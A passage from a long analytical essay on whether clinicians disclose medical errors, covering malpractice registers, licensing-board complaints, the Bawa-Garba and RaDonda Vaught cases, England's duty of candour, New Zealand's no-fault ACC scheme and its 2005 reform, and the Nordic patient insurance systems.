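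An early settlement after an honest disclosure can leave a record. If the hospital offers money before the patient has written anything, and the patient accepts, there is nothing to report. But an offer often starts a negotiation, and most of the people Moore and her colleagues interviewed about these programmes thought it helpful to include the patient's lawyer. A lawyer makes the process fairer to the patient, and one who finds the offer too low will probably ask for more in a letter. If the letter identifies the surgeon, the insurer's payment goes into the register.

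The surgeon who admitted the error the next morning then has the same kind of entry as one who denied everything for three years before settling, while a surgeon whose patient never learns of the error has no entry. The register therefore does most to deter disclosure of hidden errors, for which the legal risk of speaking is already greatest.

The University of Michigan largely avoided this problem by paying patients in its own name. This protects clinicians who disclose errors, but if a surgeon's errors have injured several people, another hospital considering hiring her can't find that out from the register.

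### Complaints to the board

When a licensing board receives a patient's complaint or a report of a malpractice payment, its staff usually first check whether the board regulates the matter, though procedures differ between states. If it does, they ask for the medical records and the clinician's own account, and often have another clinician review the care. The board can then close the case, agree a sanction with the clinician or hold a formal hearing. If it restricts a licence because of the clinician's competence or conduct, it generally has to report the restriction to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), where hospitals and boards in other states can find it.

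Abolishing malpractice suits would not remove the risk of professional discipline. New Zealand and the Nordic countries, which compensate most injured patients without a lawsuit, still discipline clinicians.

Regulators seldom end doctors' careers. In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors and investigates complaints about them, and a tribunal can restrict their practice, suspend them or strike them off the register. According to The Hippocratic Post, a medical news site, about 9,000 doctors a year were reported to the GMC and about 160 were suspended or struck off, fewer than 2 in 100. These figures are roughly a decade old. They also include complaints about behaviour outside work, so they do not measure the risk of being sanctioned after admitting a clinical error.

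### What a complaint does to a doctor

A complaint can harm a doctor long before it is decided. In *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise*, Bourne, Wynants and colleagues (2015) invited 95,636 members of the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, to complete an anonymous survey. They compared doctors who had a complaint under way or resolved within the past six months with doctors who had never had one. The table shows the share of doctors with moderate to severe symptoms of depression and anxiety, and the share who reported thoughts of self-harm. A serious untoward incident is a hospital's formal investigation of an event such as an unexpected death.

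| Recent complaint | Depression | Anxiety | Thoughts of self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ever | 9.5% | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Informal complaint | 12.0% | 12.0% | 6.4% |
| Formal written complaint | 15.6% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| Serious untoward incident | 16.1% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Referral to the GMC | 26.3% | 22.3% | 15.3% |

Distress rises with the seriousness of the procedure, and rises most when the licence is at stake. The survey can't prove that the complaints caused the distress, because depressed doctors may also attract more complaints. Only 7,926 doctors (8.3% of those invited) finished the questionnaire, and those with a grievance against the regulator had more reason than most to spend half an hour on it. But Bourne and colleagues point out that the doctors hurt most by the process may not have responded, and that the survey could not reach those who had left medicine.

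The evidence on defensive practice is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Bourne and colleagues report that 84% of doctors engaged in "hedging", such as ordering more tests than necessary, and 46% in "avoidance", such as turning away high-risk patients. But they counted any score above zero, so the 84% would include a doctor who had only rarely ordered a needless test. Doctors with a recent complaint were only slightly more likely to hedge than those who had never had one (89% against 82%). Doctors with an older complaint were, if anything, a little less likely to avoid difficult work than those with none (43% against 46%).

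Complaints may still change practice despite the small differences. Bourne and colleagues asked doctors without a complaint how they had reacted to colleagues' complaints, and 73% said they had changed the way they practised. Fear may spread through a department until colleagues are affected almost as much as the doctor who received the complaint. But if the threat to a licence were the main cause of defensive practice, doctors referred to the GMC should have been the most defensive, and they were not clearly so. The type of complaint made no meaningful difference to how much a doctor avoided difficult work.

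The survey also found that one doctor in five felt victimised for having blown the whistle on clinical or managerial failings, which is a good reason to hesitate before reporting a colleague's error or one's own. It provides little evidence about disclosure to patients, because its defensive-practice scales covered tests, referrals, admissions and procedures, and none of these shows whether a doctor who had harmed a patient would explain the harm to them.

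### The Bawa-Garba case

Jack Adcock, aged six, died in 2011 in the care of Dr Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a senior trainee paediatrician in England. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. According to Healthcare Leader, a tribunal declined to strike her off in June 2017, but the General Medical Council took the case to the High Court, which removed her from the register in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August 2018.

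British doctors write reflections, notes on what went well or badly in their work, for their training and annual appraisals. According to Pulse's *Half of doctors fear facing blame for errors due to system failings*, doctors believed that Bawa-Garba's reflections had informed the expert evidence at her trial. In a survey Pulse launched in April 2018, 351 of 682 respondents (51%) said that because of the case they had stopped writing reflections for their appraisals or changed how they wrote them. The following month the British Medical Association began a larger survey, *Caring, supportive, collaborative?* (2018), in which three-quarters of 7,887 doctors were cautious about recording reflections in case these were used against them. Of all respondents, 55% feared unfair blame for errors, and nearly half said they practised defensively.

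Pulse named the case in its question and invited doctors to blame it, and the doctors angriest about the case were probably the most eager to answer. "Changed" could also mean something harmless, such as leaving out details that might identify a patient.

Researchers at University College London happened to be surveying doctors about their attitudes to the GMC, to reflection and to raising concerns when the High Court ruled. The survey had begun in September 2017, and 474 doctors had taken part by February 2019. Those who answered while the tribunal and the courts were dealing with Bawa-Garba were more negative about the GMC, according to *Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case*. But Kingsley Napley's *New research on the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case* (2021) summarises the researchers' conclusion that doctors' willingness to reflect and raise concerns probably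 depends more on their workplace and their own sense of professionalism than on how the GMC handles famous cases. This design deserves more weight than Pulse's because it did not ask doctors to attribute their behaviour to the case. It still relied on what doctors said, and different doctors answered at different times.

A written reflection goes to a supervisor or appraiser, so it is closer to reporting than to disclosure. A doctor could stop writing reflections and still tell patients everything, or do the reverse. There is little direct evidence that clinicians' fear for their licences keeps them from telling patients about errors. The surveys are evidence that regulators frighten doctors, and weaker evidence that frightened doctors write less down.

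A licensing inquiry should also favour disclosure more than a lawsuit does, because an admission in court mostly helps the other side. Charlie Massey, then the GMC's chief executive, told Pulse that doctors facing a complaint can use evidence of openness and insight to help show that they are fit to practise. If boards do behave this way, hiding an error is riskier than disclosing it for any doctor who might be caught. But doctors may not believe that boards do, and the Bawa-Garba case gave them a reason to doubt it.

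### A nurse's conviction and Kentucky's response

RaDonda Vaught was a critical care nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. In 2017 she mistakenly gave Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, and Murphey died. Vaught admitted the mistake. She lost her nursing licence, a Tennessee jury convicted her in 2022, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

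Nurses could easily read the verdict as a warning against admitting anything. Ladd's *Criminal immunity for KY medical providers who make mistakes* mentions protests and resignations after the verdict. But one case can't show how often an admission leads to a prosecution, and no one measured whether nurses told patients less afterwards.

In March 2024 neighbouring Kentucky became the first state to shield clinicians from criminal charges over medical mistakes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1st state passes law to decriminalize medical errors*. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to immunity from criminal liability for health care providers* (2024) is narrower than the headlines suggest. It grants immunity for harm from any act or omission in providing health services, except for "gross negligence or wanton, willful, malicious,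 or intentional misconduct". A prosecutor in a case like Vaught's would presumably argue that giving a paralysing drug by mistake was grossly negligent, and the two sides would dispute that question instead.

The act also offers no protection from lawsuits or the licensing board, and it does not affect the Data Bank. A nurse who hides an ordinary mistake has the same immunity from prosecution for that mistake as one who reports it, so the act may ease clinicians' fears but gives them no new reason to disclose errors.

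### When a penalty for silence works

A duty to disclose is meant to supply that reason. Whether it does depends on how likely concealment is to fail. Suppose that an error costs a clinician A once the patient knows about it, in money, distress and damage to her career, and that it costs the same whether she tells him or he finds out some other way. If she stays silent, the chance of discovery is q, and discovery brings an extra penalty P for having hidden the error. Silence then costs her q × (A + P) on average, and telling the patient costs A. She does better to tell him if

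P > A × (1 − q) / q

| Chance that concealment fails | Penalty needed to make disclosure the cheaper choice |
|---|---|
| 80% | A quarter of the cost of admission |
| 50% | The same as the cost of admission |
| 20% | 4 times the cost of admission |
| 5% | 19 times the cost of admission |

A modest penalty for concealment is enough to make a surgeon disclose the sponge in Gallagher's survey, because the patient will probably discover it. For an internal injury that nobody else noticed, the penalty would have to be enormous. But if admitting the error already puts a surgeon's licence at risk, no regulator can threaten her with a penalty 19 times as severe. A duty to disclose is therefore weakest for errors that are both serious and well hidden, which are the ones patients most need to hear about.

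Treating honest admissions more leniently can encourage disclosure more than raising the penalty for concealment. If admitting an error harms a clinician half as much as having it discovered, rather than equally, and the chance of discovery is 20%, the added penalty needed to deter concealment falls from 4 times the harm of a discovered error to 1.5 times.

Nobody knows the value of q, since successful concealment leaves no trace, and the Harvard records are consistent with both low and high values. The formula also leaves out conscience, which makes silence distressing even when no one finds out. Professional codes, such as the American Medical Association's, rely mainly on conscience. British regulators impose a professional duty of candour on individual doctors, nurses and dentists, who can face a fitness-to-practise case if they break it.

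A 2002 Pennsylvania statute puts the duty to disclose on the institution. A hospital must notify a patient in writing within seven days of a "serious event", broadly an unanticipated injury from care that requires further treatment, or a death. The state can fine a hospital that fails to notify the patient. Under the same statute, the notice is not an admission of liability, which reduces the legal risk of disclosing.

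### England's duty of candour

England's statutory duty also falls on organisations. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) explains that the duty applies to every provider registered with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and social care. It arises when something unintended or unexpected happens during care and, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, has caused or might cause death or moderate or severe harm. Once the provider knows of the incident, it must tell the patient or family in person, apologise, explain what it knows and what it will investigate, and offer support. It must then put all this in writing. If a provider fails to comply, the CQC can fine it, remove its registration, or prosecute it without a prior warning.

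These serious penalties fall on the employer, which can disclose only the errors it knows about. If a surgeon tells nobody about an internal injury, her hospital has not knowingly broken the duty. Disclosure under the statute therefore depends on clinicians reporting errors, and it won't happen if a clinician is too frightened to tell her manager. She personally risks sanctions only under the separate professional duty.

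Whether the duty applies also depends on how a professional classifies the event. Some respondents to the department's call for evidence pointed out that a known but unlikely complication may or may not count as "unexpected". A doctor who dreads the conversation can plausibly classify such a complication as expected and avoid it. Only 21% of respondents thought that providers categorised and recorded incidents correctly.

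Only 23% of respondents thought that providers complied with the duty when an incident occurred. The share was 39% among health and care professionals, 31% among organisations, 4% among patients and zero among family members. The 23% is not an estimate of how often hospitals comply, because the department received only 261 responses, all from people who chose to reply, and a family that had received a prompt and honest explanation would have had little reason to respond. Many respondents also confused the organisation's duty with the individual one.

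In their comments, respondents said that staff still hesitated because they feared that an apology, which the duty requires, would admit liability. Others described template letters and a "tick-box exercise" that met the rules but showed no compassion. One family member alleged that providers deny an incident "until they have seen if the notifiable person has any evidence".

Just over half of the respondents (52%) thought the CQC's enforcement was inadequate, and many had seen little or no sign of sanctions. If managers never see a penalty imposed, they will soon stop considering it, however severe it is.

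Doctors describe their own openness more favourably than patients do. In an undated survey by the Medical Defence Union, which advises and represents doctors facing claims and complaints, 60% said the duty had made them more likely to apologise and explain when something went wrong. Another 39% said it had changed nothing because they already did so (MDU's *Doctors concerned about being blamed when admitting mistakes*). Of these surveys, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of a duty on disclosure, and the result is encouraging. But almost none of the doctors admitted to falling short, which is hard to believe given the patients' accounts, and few people tell their own defence organisation that they ignore a legal duty.

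### Candour legislation in 2025 and 2026

The department published its findings ahead of a final response to the review. In May 2024 the Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how contaminated blood products had infected NHS patients, had recommended extending the duty of candour to individual leaders of NHS organisations, the people who decide what a hospital says. In November 2024 the government began a consultation on regulating NHS managers, which asked whether they should have a professional duty of candour.

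The government introduced a much broader measure, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough Law, in September 2025. It is popularly named after the 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 Liverpool fans, after which the police covered up their own mistakes. AP (2026) reports that the House of Commons approved the bill unanimously in July 2026, after a delay over how it would apply to the intelligence services. It had not yet become law when UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page was last updated, on 26 November 2026.

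The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require public authorities and officials to act with candour, and would make it an offence for them to mislead the public. The law firm Keoghs thinks that healthcare providers carrying out public functions may count as public authorities (*Public Office (Accountability) Bill moves through Parliament*), so the bill could apply to hospitals. But the bill's long title ties enforcement of the duty to officials' "dealings with inquiries and investigations". It would therefore be much riskier for a hospital to lie to an inquiry, though a doctor deciding what to tell a patient would feel that pressure mainly if she expected an investigation.

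## New Zealand: compensation without lawsuits

Since 1974, New Zealand law has barred patients injured by medical treatment from suing for compensatory damages. In return, a public insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), pays for injuries regardless of who caused them. If fear of lawsuits were the main reason clinicians hide errors, New Zealand's clinicians should be unusually open about theirs.

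New Zealand also offers a rare test of whether fear for their licences keeps clinicians from disclosing errors. Until July 2005 some patients could get compensation only if ACC found that a clinician had made an error, and these findings went to the Medical Council, which registers doctors. Since then, compensation has not depended on a finding of error.

### How the scheme works

ACC covers all kinds of personal injury and has included medical injuries from the start. It helps pay for treatment and rehabilitation and replaces lost earnings, but pays nothing for pain and suffering. *Improving reconciliation following medical injury* (Moore and Mello, 2017) reports that patients file claims free of charge through a health professional, who need not be the one who treated them. Few claimants use a lawyer.

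If Kimberly Hiatt's tenfold overdose had happened in Auckland, a doctor could have helped the baby's parents file a claim. ACC would still have had to decide whether the calcium caused the death, which is hard to establish when a baby is already critically ill. But nobody would have needed to prove negligence, and Hiatt's admission could not have helped the parents win compensatory damages from her or the hospital. This also makes indemnity cover cheap for doctors, who paid about £790 a year for it in 2017.

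Patients can still bring one kind of suit, for exemplary damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the patient (Andrew, 2025, *A no-fault approach to medical error*). They need lawyers and medical experts to prove that the clinician intended harm or was recklessly indifferent to it. Few patients try, and a mistake such as a misplaced decimal point would be very unlikely to qualify.

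### The error test before July 2005

*Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury* (Bismark, Brennan and colleagues, 2006) describes two ways in which a medical injury could qualify for compensation between 1992 and 2005. A "medical mishap" was a rare and severe consequence of properly given treatment. Rare meant that it occurred in no more than 1% of cases, and severe meant that it caused death, more than 14 days in hospital or significant disability for more than 28 days. A "medical error" was a failure to treat the patient with reasonable care and skill, which is close to the American definition of negligence.

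If an operation left 3% of patients with nerve damage, a patient with this complication could not claim for a mishap, however badly it affected her, because it was too common. She could get compensation only if ACC found that her surgeon had been careless, and ACC would report that finding to the Medical Council. A surgeon who helped her claim was therefore helping to build a case against himself. Fear of punishment or a damaged reputation kept some doctors out of the claims process, and some patients stayed out too, perhaps because they did not want to get their doctor into trouble.

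On 1 July 2005 a single category, treatment injury, replaced mishap and error:

| | 1992 to June 2005 | Since July 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Can patients sue for compensation? | No | No |
| Which injuries qualify? | Rare and severe mishaps, and injuries from error | Injuries caused by treatment, with some exceptions |
| Must ACC find fault? | Yes, unless the injury was a mishap | No |
| What goes to the authorities? | Every finding of error | Any risk of harm to the public |

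The bar on lawsuits did not change in 2005, so it can't explain any change in doctors' behaviour after that date. If lawsuits had been the main obstacle, doctors should have been about equally open before and after the reform. If they mainly feared discipline, they should have been guarded before 2005 and more open afterwards. If shame or the difficulty of the conversation kept them quiet, they should have been guarded throughout.

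### How open doctors were before the reform

A quarter of a century without lawsuits had not made New Zealand's hospitals noticeably better than others at encouraging staff to report errors. In 2000 Blendon, Schoen and colleagues (2001), in *Physicians' Views on Quality of Care*, surveyed about 500 physicians in each of five countries, including 493 in New Zealand. The Commonwealth Fund (2001), the American foundation that sponsored the survey, published its charts. One question was whether hospital staff were discouraged from reporting medical errors, or not encouraged to report them. The table shows the share of physicians who said that they were:

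| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 66% | 38% |
| Canada | 41% | 64% |
| New Zealand | 64% | 46% |
| United Kingdom | 63% | 28% |
| United States | 41% | 44% |

The figures for generalists come from a chart by the foundation's president, Davis (2001), in *The Quality of American Health Care*. Those for specialists come from the survey's press release, which MedicalSearch reprinted as *Doctors in five countries see decline in quality of care*. The two sets are easy to confuse because 64% is the figure for both New Zealand's generalists and Canada's specialists.

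The *New Zealand Herald*'s report, by Francesca Mold, gives the right percentages for New Zealand but overstates what they mean. It describes the generalists as "general hospital doctors", although they were general practitioners and primary care physicians. It also says that doctors felt staff were encouraged not to report errors, but the 64% includes those who thought only that nobody encouraged reporting. Its opening claim that almost two-thirds of New Zealand's doctors held this view is a little high, because the combined figure for the sample's roughly 400 generalists and 100 specialists is about 60%.

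Ron Paterson, who handled patients' complaints as Health and Disability Commissioner, told the *Herald* he was surprised by the result because New Zealand's doctors had legal protections that doctors in the other countries lacked. He thought people might believe "it is better to keep their mouth shut about errors".

New Zealand's generalists gave a much worse account of hospitals than American generalists. But generalists in Australia and Britain, where patients can sue, gave almost the same answers as those in New Zealand. The law may explain the gap less well than where the doctors work, since most general practitioners in all three countries work outside hospitals, while many North American family doctors at the time also looked after hospital patients. Specialists probably knew more about hospitals, and their answers in New Zealand and the United States were too close to tell apart, given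 a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for 100 people.

The survey asked about reporting by hospital staff, so the answers are weak evidence of what anyone told patients. Some of the failure to report may also have had practical causes. Ian Powell, who headed the Association of Salaried Medical Specialists, blamed years of under-resourcing and a lack of reporting systems. Even so, the result suggests that abolishing lawsuits is not enough to make a medical culture open.

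A review of New Zealand hospital records had more favourable results. *Acknowledgement of "no fault" medical injury* found that clinicians' notes often acknowledged that treatment had injured the patient, and it calls the level of acknowledgement "remarkably high". However, the reviewers identified injuries from those same records, so they would probably have missed any that nobody wrote down. A note also doesn't show that anyone told the patient, and one such as "wound infection after surgery" can fully describe the harm without mentioning a mistake. The review has no comparable figure from a country where patients can sue for malpractice.

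Claims indirectly indicate what patients knew. Bismark and colleagues used a review of 6,579 admissions to public hospitals in 1998, in which reviewers had found 850 adverse events and judged 210 of them eligible for compensation. Only 6 of the 210 (2.9%) had led to a claim. ACC had also accepted four claims that the reviewers thought ineligible, and including them raises the share to 4.8%. Both figures are probably somewhat low, because ACC usually processed falls in hospital as ordinary accidents and received unusually few claims for injuries in 1998.

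The Harvard study of New York hospitals found that about 1.5% of negligently injured patients filed a claim, which normally required a lawyer and proof of negligence. Making claims free and removing the need for a lawyer seems to have raised that share only slightly in New Zealand. One likely reason is that many patients there did not know their treatment had harmed them.

Bismark and colleagues also suggest that money mattered less to these patients, because hospital care is free and the awards were small (the median was NZ$4,305). They point out that dental injuries during anaesthesia were among the most common reasons for claiming, and that New Zealanders pay for much of their own dental care. This supports their suggestion, but a chipped tooth is also hard to overlook, so the dental claims fit the first explanation just as well.

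The odds of claiming were about a third as high for patients in the poorest areas as for those in the most privileged areas. Compared with patients who were neither Māori nor Pacific, Māori patients had about half the odds of claiming and Pacific patients about a quarter. If these groups were less likely to know about the scheme, they depended more on a clinician to tell them they could claim.

Bismark and colleagues, who knew the scheme well, judged that what remained of the fault test had "almost certainly inhibited disclosure", but their study did not record what doctors told patients.

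### More help with claims

After July 2005, doctors began helping more patients to claim compensation, as one would expect if fear of the Medical Council had held them back. This is the clearest response to the reform.

The reform also let more patients qualify, so some of the increase would have happened even if doctors had been no more willing to help. Bismark and colleagues thought the number of eligible patients might triple. If 3% of eligible patients claimed both before and after the reform, the 210 eligible injuries in the 1998 sample would produce about 6 claims under the old rules, and 630 would produce about 19 under the new ones. To isolate the effect of reduced fear, researchers would need the claim rate among patients who would have qualified under both the old and new rules.

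A clinician can also help with a claim without admitting an error. The surgeon whose patient has nerve damage can now write truthfully that the operation caused it, and ACC can pay the patient without asking whether he was careless. If he was careless, the form gives him no reason to tell her. Most treatment injury claims show no sign of error, and only 19% of the people Moore and Mello interviewed had injuries that would have counted as medical error under the old law.

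In Gallagher's survey of American and Canadian physicians, more than half chose a statement that mentioned the harm but not an error. Since the 2005 reform, a New Zealand patient who hears only about the harm can still be compensated, while an American patient may never discover that she has a malpractice claim. Partial disclosure therefore costs New Zealand patients less money, although they may still not learn that there was an error.

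### What hospitals and patients said after 2005

The most direct evidence about disclosure after the reform comes from the public hospitals. Malcolm and Barnett (2007), in *Disclosure of treatment injury in New Zealand's no-fault compensation system*, sent a questionnaire to all 21 district health boards, which ran those hospitals, and 90% replied. They then interviewed the chief clinical advisers and quality managers of 11 boards by telephone. Most respondents said their board had a disclosure policy or was developing one. The boards reported a high level of disclosure, even of preventable harm, and all said that disclosing now felt safer than not disclosing.

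This looks like a change of attitude soon after the reform. The boards' reasoning makes sense, because concealment risks a worse complaint later and an honest explanation no longer exposes the hospital to damages or a finding of error by ACC. But the boards were describing their own conduct, and managers can't count errors that clinicians never mention. Malcolm and Barnett also note that some grassroots clinicians did not think disclosure was safer. Their doubt matters more than the agreement among managers, because a clinician usually decides whether anybody learns of a hidden error.

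Other things were changing at the time of the reform, so hospitals might have written disclosure policies in these years even if the compensation rules had stayed the same. According to Jonathan Scragg, a government-commissioned review of how the country dealt with adverse medical events, published in March 2001, had found significant problems with the complaints process. In early 2004 the Medical Council of New Zealand was consulting doctors on *Disclosure Of Harm*, a draft statement about telling patients of harm. Findings of medical error still went to the Council at the time, which gave doctors a reason to avoid openness even as the Council was preparing advice on it.

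Some doctors thought the reform had left much undone. In August 2006 the *New Zealand Medical Journal* published a paper on what else hospitals needed "besides 'no-fault'" to learn from mistakes. Scoop's *Hospitals will be safer if we learn from mistakes* (2006) quotes Ross Boswell, chairman of the New Zealand Medical Association, saying that doctors "need to feel comfortable reporting mistakes".

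Patients gave a less encouraging account than the boards. Moore and Mello chose New Zealand because they expected a country without malpractice suits to be good at repairing relationships after an injury. Between March and July 2015, Moore interviewed 56 injured patients and 6 parents of injured children, as well as hospital administrators, lawyers and ACC staff. Only 17 of the 62 patients and parents (27%) felt that anyone had heard them. Others said clinicians interrupted, or kept returning to the medical record when patients wanted to explain how the injury had affected their lives.

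One patient decided never to return to a New Zealand hospital that had told him, as he remembered it, "We're sorry you felt our care was disappointing". The hospital had no damages claim to fear, so evasive apologies must also have causes other than avoiding a legal admission, such as embarrassment, institutional habit or concern about a complaint.

These interviews can't show how often clinicians disclose errors. Moore and Mello accepted only people who had already been through a hospital's disclosure process, which excluded patients who had never been told of an error. The sample may also overstate dissatisfaction with the process. Forty-four of the 62 participants came from a support group for injured people, and the other 18 joined through snowball sampling, in which participants help find others.

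Clinicians took part in many of the conversations. Only nine patients said they had no chance to speak to those who treated them, and seven of them felt aggrieved about it. Nearly all the patients (59 of 62) particularly valued an in-person apology from the practitioner involved. All of them said that "I'm sorry" could ring hollow unless the speaker acknowledged the harm and accepted responsibility. Most American apology laws still allow an acceptance of responsibility to be used as evidence in court. A New Zealand doctor can accept responsibility without creating evidence for a damages claim, although the study doesn't show how many did so.

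### What remains to fear

Telling a New Zealand patient about an error still exposes the clinician to a complaint. Patients can claim from ACC and also complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent ombudsman who enforces a code of ten patients' rights. They can complain even if they have no injury. The 2005 reform removed the path from a compensation claim to the Medical Council, but patients could still complain about an error a doctor admitted. The reform therefore made it much safer for doctors to help with a claim but only a little safer to admit an error. This fits the evidence, which is stronger for help with claims than for disclosure.

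According to *Health practitioner experience of Health and Disability Commissioner investigations* (Wilkinson and Marshall, 2021), the Commissioner first assesses whether a breach of the code might have occurred, and can then take no action, call a mediation conference, refer the clinician to the body that registers the profession, or investigate. In a formal investigation, which can take two years or more, the Commissioner obtains the clinical notes and the clinician's response, seeks expert opinions, and sends both sides a provisional finding before issuing a final one.

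If the Commissioner finds a breach, the registering body may monitor the clinician's competence. Occasionally the Commissioner refers the clinician to the Director of Proceedings, who decides whether to bring charges before the Health Practitioners Disciplinary Tribunal. Andrew lists fines, suspension and cancellation of registration among the possible sanctions. The Human Rights Review Tribunal can also award money for emotional harm or loss of dignity. In exceptional cases, the police can prosecute over a death.

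Complaints are common, but most do not lead to a finding against the doctor. Cunningham's doctoral thesis, *The complaints and disciplinary process in New Zealand* (2005), found that one in three doctors had received a complaint, that 5.7% received one each year, and that 15% of complaints were upheld. If no doctor received more than one complaint in a year, fewer than one doctor in 100 had a complaint upheld annually. In 2019–20, the Commissioner investigated only 5.6% of complaints.

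According to the American Medical Association, about one in three practising American physicians has been sued, which is roughly the share of New Zealand doctors who had faced a complaint. Both figures include doctors with years of practice ahead of them, so the risk over a whole career must be higher in each country. A complaint puts much less money at risk than a lawsuit, but it still takes up a doctor's time, threatens her reputation, and can reach the body that controls her registration.

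Wilkinson and Marshall interviewed 13 doctors, nurses and midwives whom the Commissioner had investigated. Most found the adversarial process more distressing than the event that led to it. The full investigations took between two and eight years. One nurse described living with the possibility that any phone call or email might bring another question. A midwife said investigators had accused her of altering her notes to cover something up. Three of the 13 gave up their registration during or after the investigation, and an employer dismissed another.

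These 13 people answered advertisements in professional newsletters, and those with the worst experiences may have been the most eager to talk. Their stories also provide little evidence that disclosing an error is risky. At first, none of them knew that the patient had come to harm or was unhappy. Some found out within days or weeks, and others only when the Commissioner's letter arrived months or years later. The complaints do not appear to have started with an admission, so staying silent would not obviously have prevented them.

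The Commissioner's process also produces apologies that neither side values much. After an investigation, the Commissioner recommends that clinicians apologise to the patient or family in writing. One general practitioner said she had harmed a patient and "was told to write a nice sorry letter". Another resented having to apologise for care that the Commissioner had accepted as clinically sound. A patient in Moore and Mello's study dismissed a doctor's letter as "crocodile tears" because the doctor had apologised only when she was under investigation. Some of the clinicians would have preferred a guided face-to-face meeting, but the Commissioner's office had used that kind of restorative approach in only six cases since 2016.

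Disclosure could prevent complaints more effectively than it prevents lawsuits. Patients in New Zealand cannot win compensation for an injury by complaining, so they complain mainly to get an explanation or to hold somebody to account, and a good conversation can provide much of that. The lawyers Moore and Mello interviewed said that patients whose clinicians had not engaged with them were the most likely to appeal. But a careless or defensive conversation could make a complaint more likely.

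Refused claims may add to the pressure on the complaints system. Andrew reports that ACC declines about 37% of treatment injury claims, and argues that it has exploited vague wording in the law to limit its spending. In the 1998 data, ACC had declined 54% of claims from hospital admissions, so the new test seems easier to meet, although the two figures cover different groups of claims. A patient whose claim ACC refuses can still complain, and the Commissioner may then question a doctor who told her that treatment caused her injury.

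### Whether separating compensation from discipline makes much difference

Separating compensation from accountability might matter little to doctors. A complaint is distressing whatever its outcome, and insurance does little about that. A doctor who can't be sued may try as hard to avoid complaints as an American doctor does to avoid lawsuits. In a thesis, Cunningham found that complaints led doctors to practise defensively, and some of Wilkinson and Marshall's participants responded to an investigation by referring more patients elsewhere or withdrawing services. Doctors also feel shame when a patient comes to harm, as they did long before anyone regulated them.

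This argument explains why New Zealand's specialists answered the 2000 survey much as American ones did. It accounts less well for the 2005 reform, since doctors started helping more patients to claim once a claim could no longer lead to discipline. It also applies better to medical practice in general than to disclosure. Ordering an unnecessary scan may reduce the risk of a complaint, but hiding an error only postpones the complaint if the patient finds out.

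Andrew, writing 20 years after the reform, thinks it is still uncertain whether the scheme has had any meaningful effect on medical practice and ethics. But he also writes in the same commentary that a no-fault system encourages clinicians to disclose harm and communicate openly. He gives no measurements of disclosure, so this second claim is a prediction about how people respond to incentives.

Nobody can say how New Zealand's doctors would behave if patients could sue them, because the scheme has covered medical injuries since 1974, long before researchers began surveying doctors about disclosure. Comparing disclosure before and after the 2005 reform doesn't help, because patients couldn't sue in either period. Comparisons with other countries are weak too, because those countries also differ from New Zealand in how they pay for care, train doctors and handle complaints. If New Zealand's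 doctors disclose about as often as American ones, the scheme may have had no effect, or they might have disclosed less without it because they would have faced lawsuits on top of the complaints process.

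## The Nordic patient insurance systems

Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark also compensate most injured patients without a malpractice suit. Unlike New Zealand, they pay mainly for injuries that better care could have avoided, and a patient who disputes a decision can still go to court. Sweden's scheme has kept compensation separate from discipline since it began in 1975, thirty years before New Zealand stopped sending findings of error to its Medical Council. A Swedish doctor who helps an injured patient make a claim therefore has little to fear from the claim itself.

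### Who pays and what a patient must show

Swedish patients once had to sue for compensation. *Administrative Compensation for Medical Injuries* (Mello, Kachalia and Studdert, 2011) reports that very few did, because the process was slow and expensive and required stronger proof than an American civil trial. In 1975 public and private care providers agreed to compensate patients through a group of insurers, and in 1997 a law made this insurance compulsory. Denmark modelled its 1992 act on the Swedish scheme.

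Norway's scheme dates from 1988. According to *Malpractice claims for pancreatic cancer in Norway*, the country's patient injury act has applied to public care since 2003 and to private care since 2009. Finland passed its Patient Injuries Act in 1986. *Change in compensated patient injuries in the treatment of Achilles tendon rupture* reports that the act requires every care provider to buy insurance and that a single Patient Insurance Centre handles all claims.

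| | Start | Who pays | What the patient must usually show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1975 | Mainly regional authorities, through Löf, an insurer they own | A better choice or use of treatment would have avoided the injury, judged with hindsight |
| Finland | 1987 | Care providers' compulsory insurance | An experienced professional would have acted differently and avoided the injury |
| Norway | 1988 | Mainly the four regional health authorities | The injury resulted from a failure in treatment |
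| Denmark | 1992 | Regional hospital authorities, from taxes | An experienced specialist would have avoided the injury, judged by what was known at the time |

Norwegian hospitals pay a small part of patient compensation themselves. *Wrist malpractice claims in Northern Norway 2005–2014* reports that the local hospital pays the first €1,054 of a claim plus 10% of the rest, up to €10,540. A hospital would therefore pay about €5,950 of a €50,000 claim.

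Filing is free, and patients rarely need a lawyer. In Sweden and Denmark, a claims handler decides each claim with advice from senior physicians. In 2009 the average paid claim was about US$20,000 in Sweden and US$40,000 in Denmark, compared with US$324,000 in the United States.

### An allergic reaction under both tests

Mello and colleagues use the example of a latex allergy to show how the avoidability standard differs from negligence. An unconscious patient arrives alone for emergency surgery at a hospital that has never treated her. She is allergic to latex, as fewer than 1 in 100 people are, and nobody there knows. The surgical team wears latex gloves, and she has a severe reaction that puts her on a ventilator for seven days.

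An American court would ask whether the team's care fell below the customary standard. Surgeons customarily wore latex gloves, and this team had no reason to suspect an allergy, so the court would find no breach. The patient would get nothing, even though the gloves caused her injury.

Under the Swedish test, the insurer decides whether a different method would have met her needs with less risk, given everything known when it considers the claim. The allergy is known by then, and latex-free gloves would have prevented the reaction, so the insurer pays.

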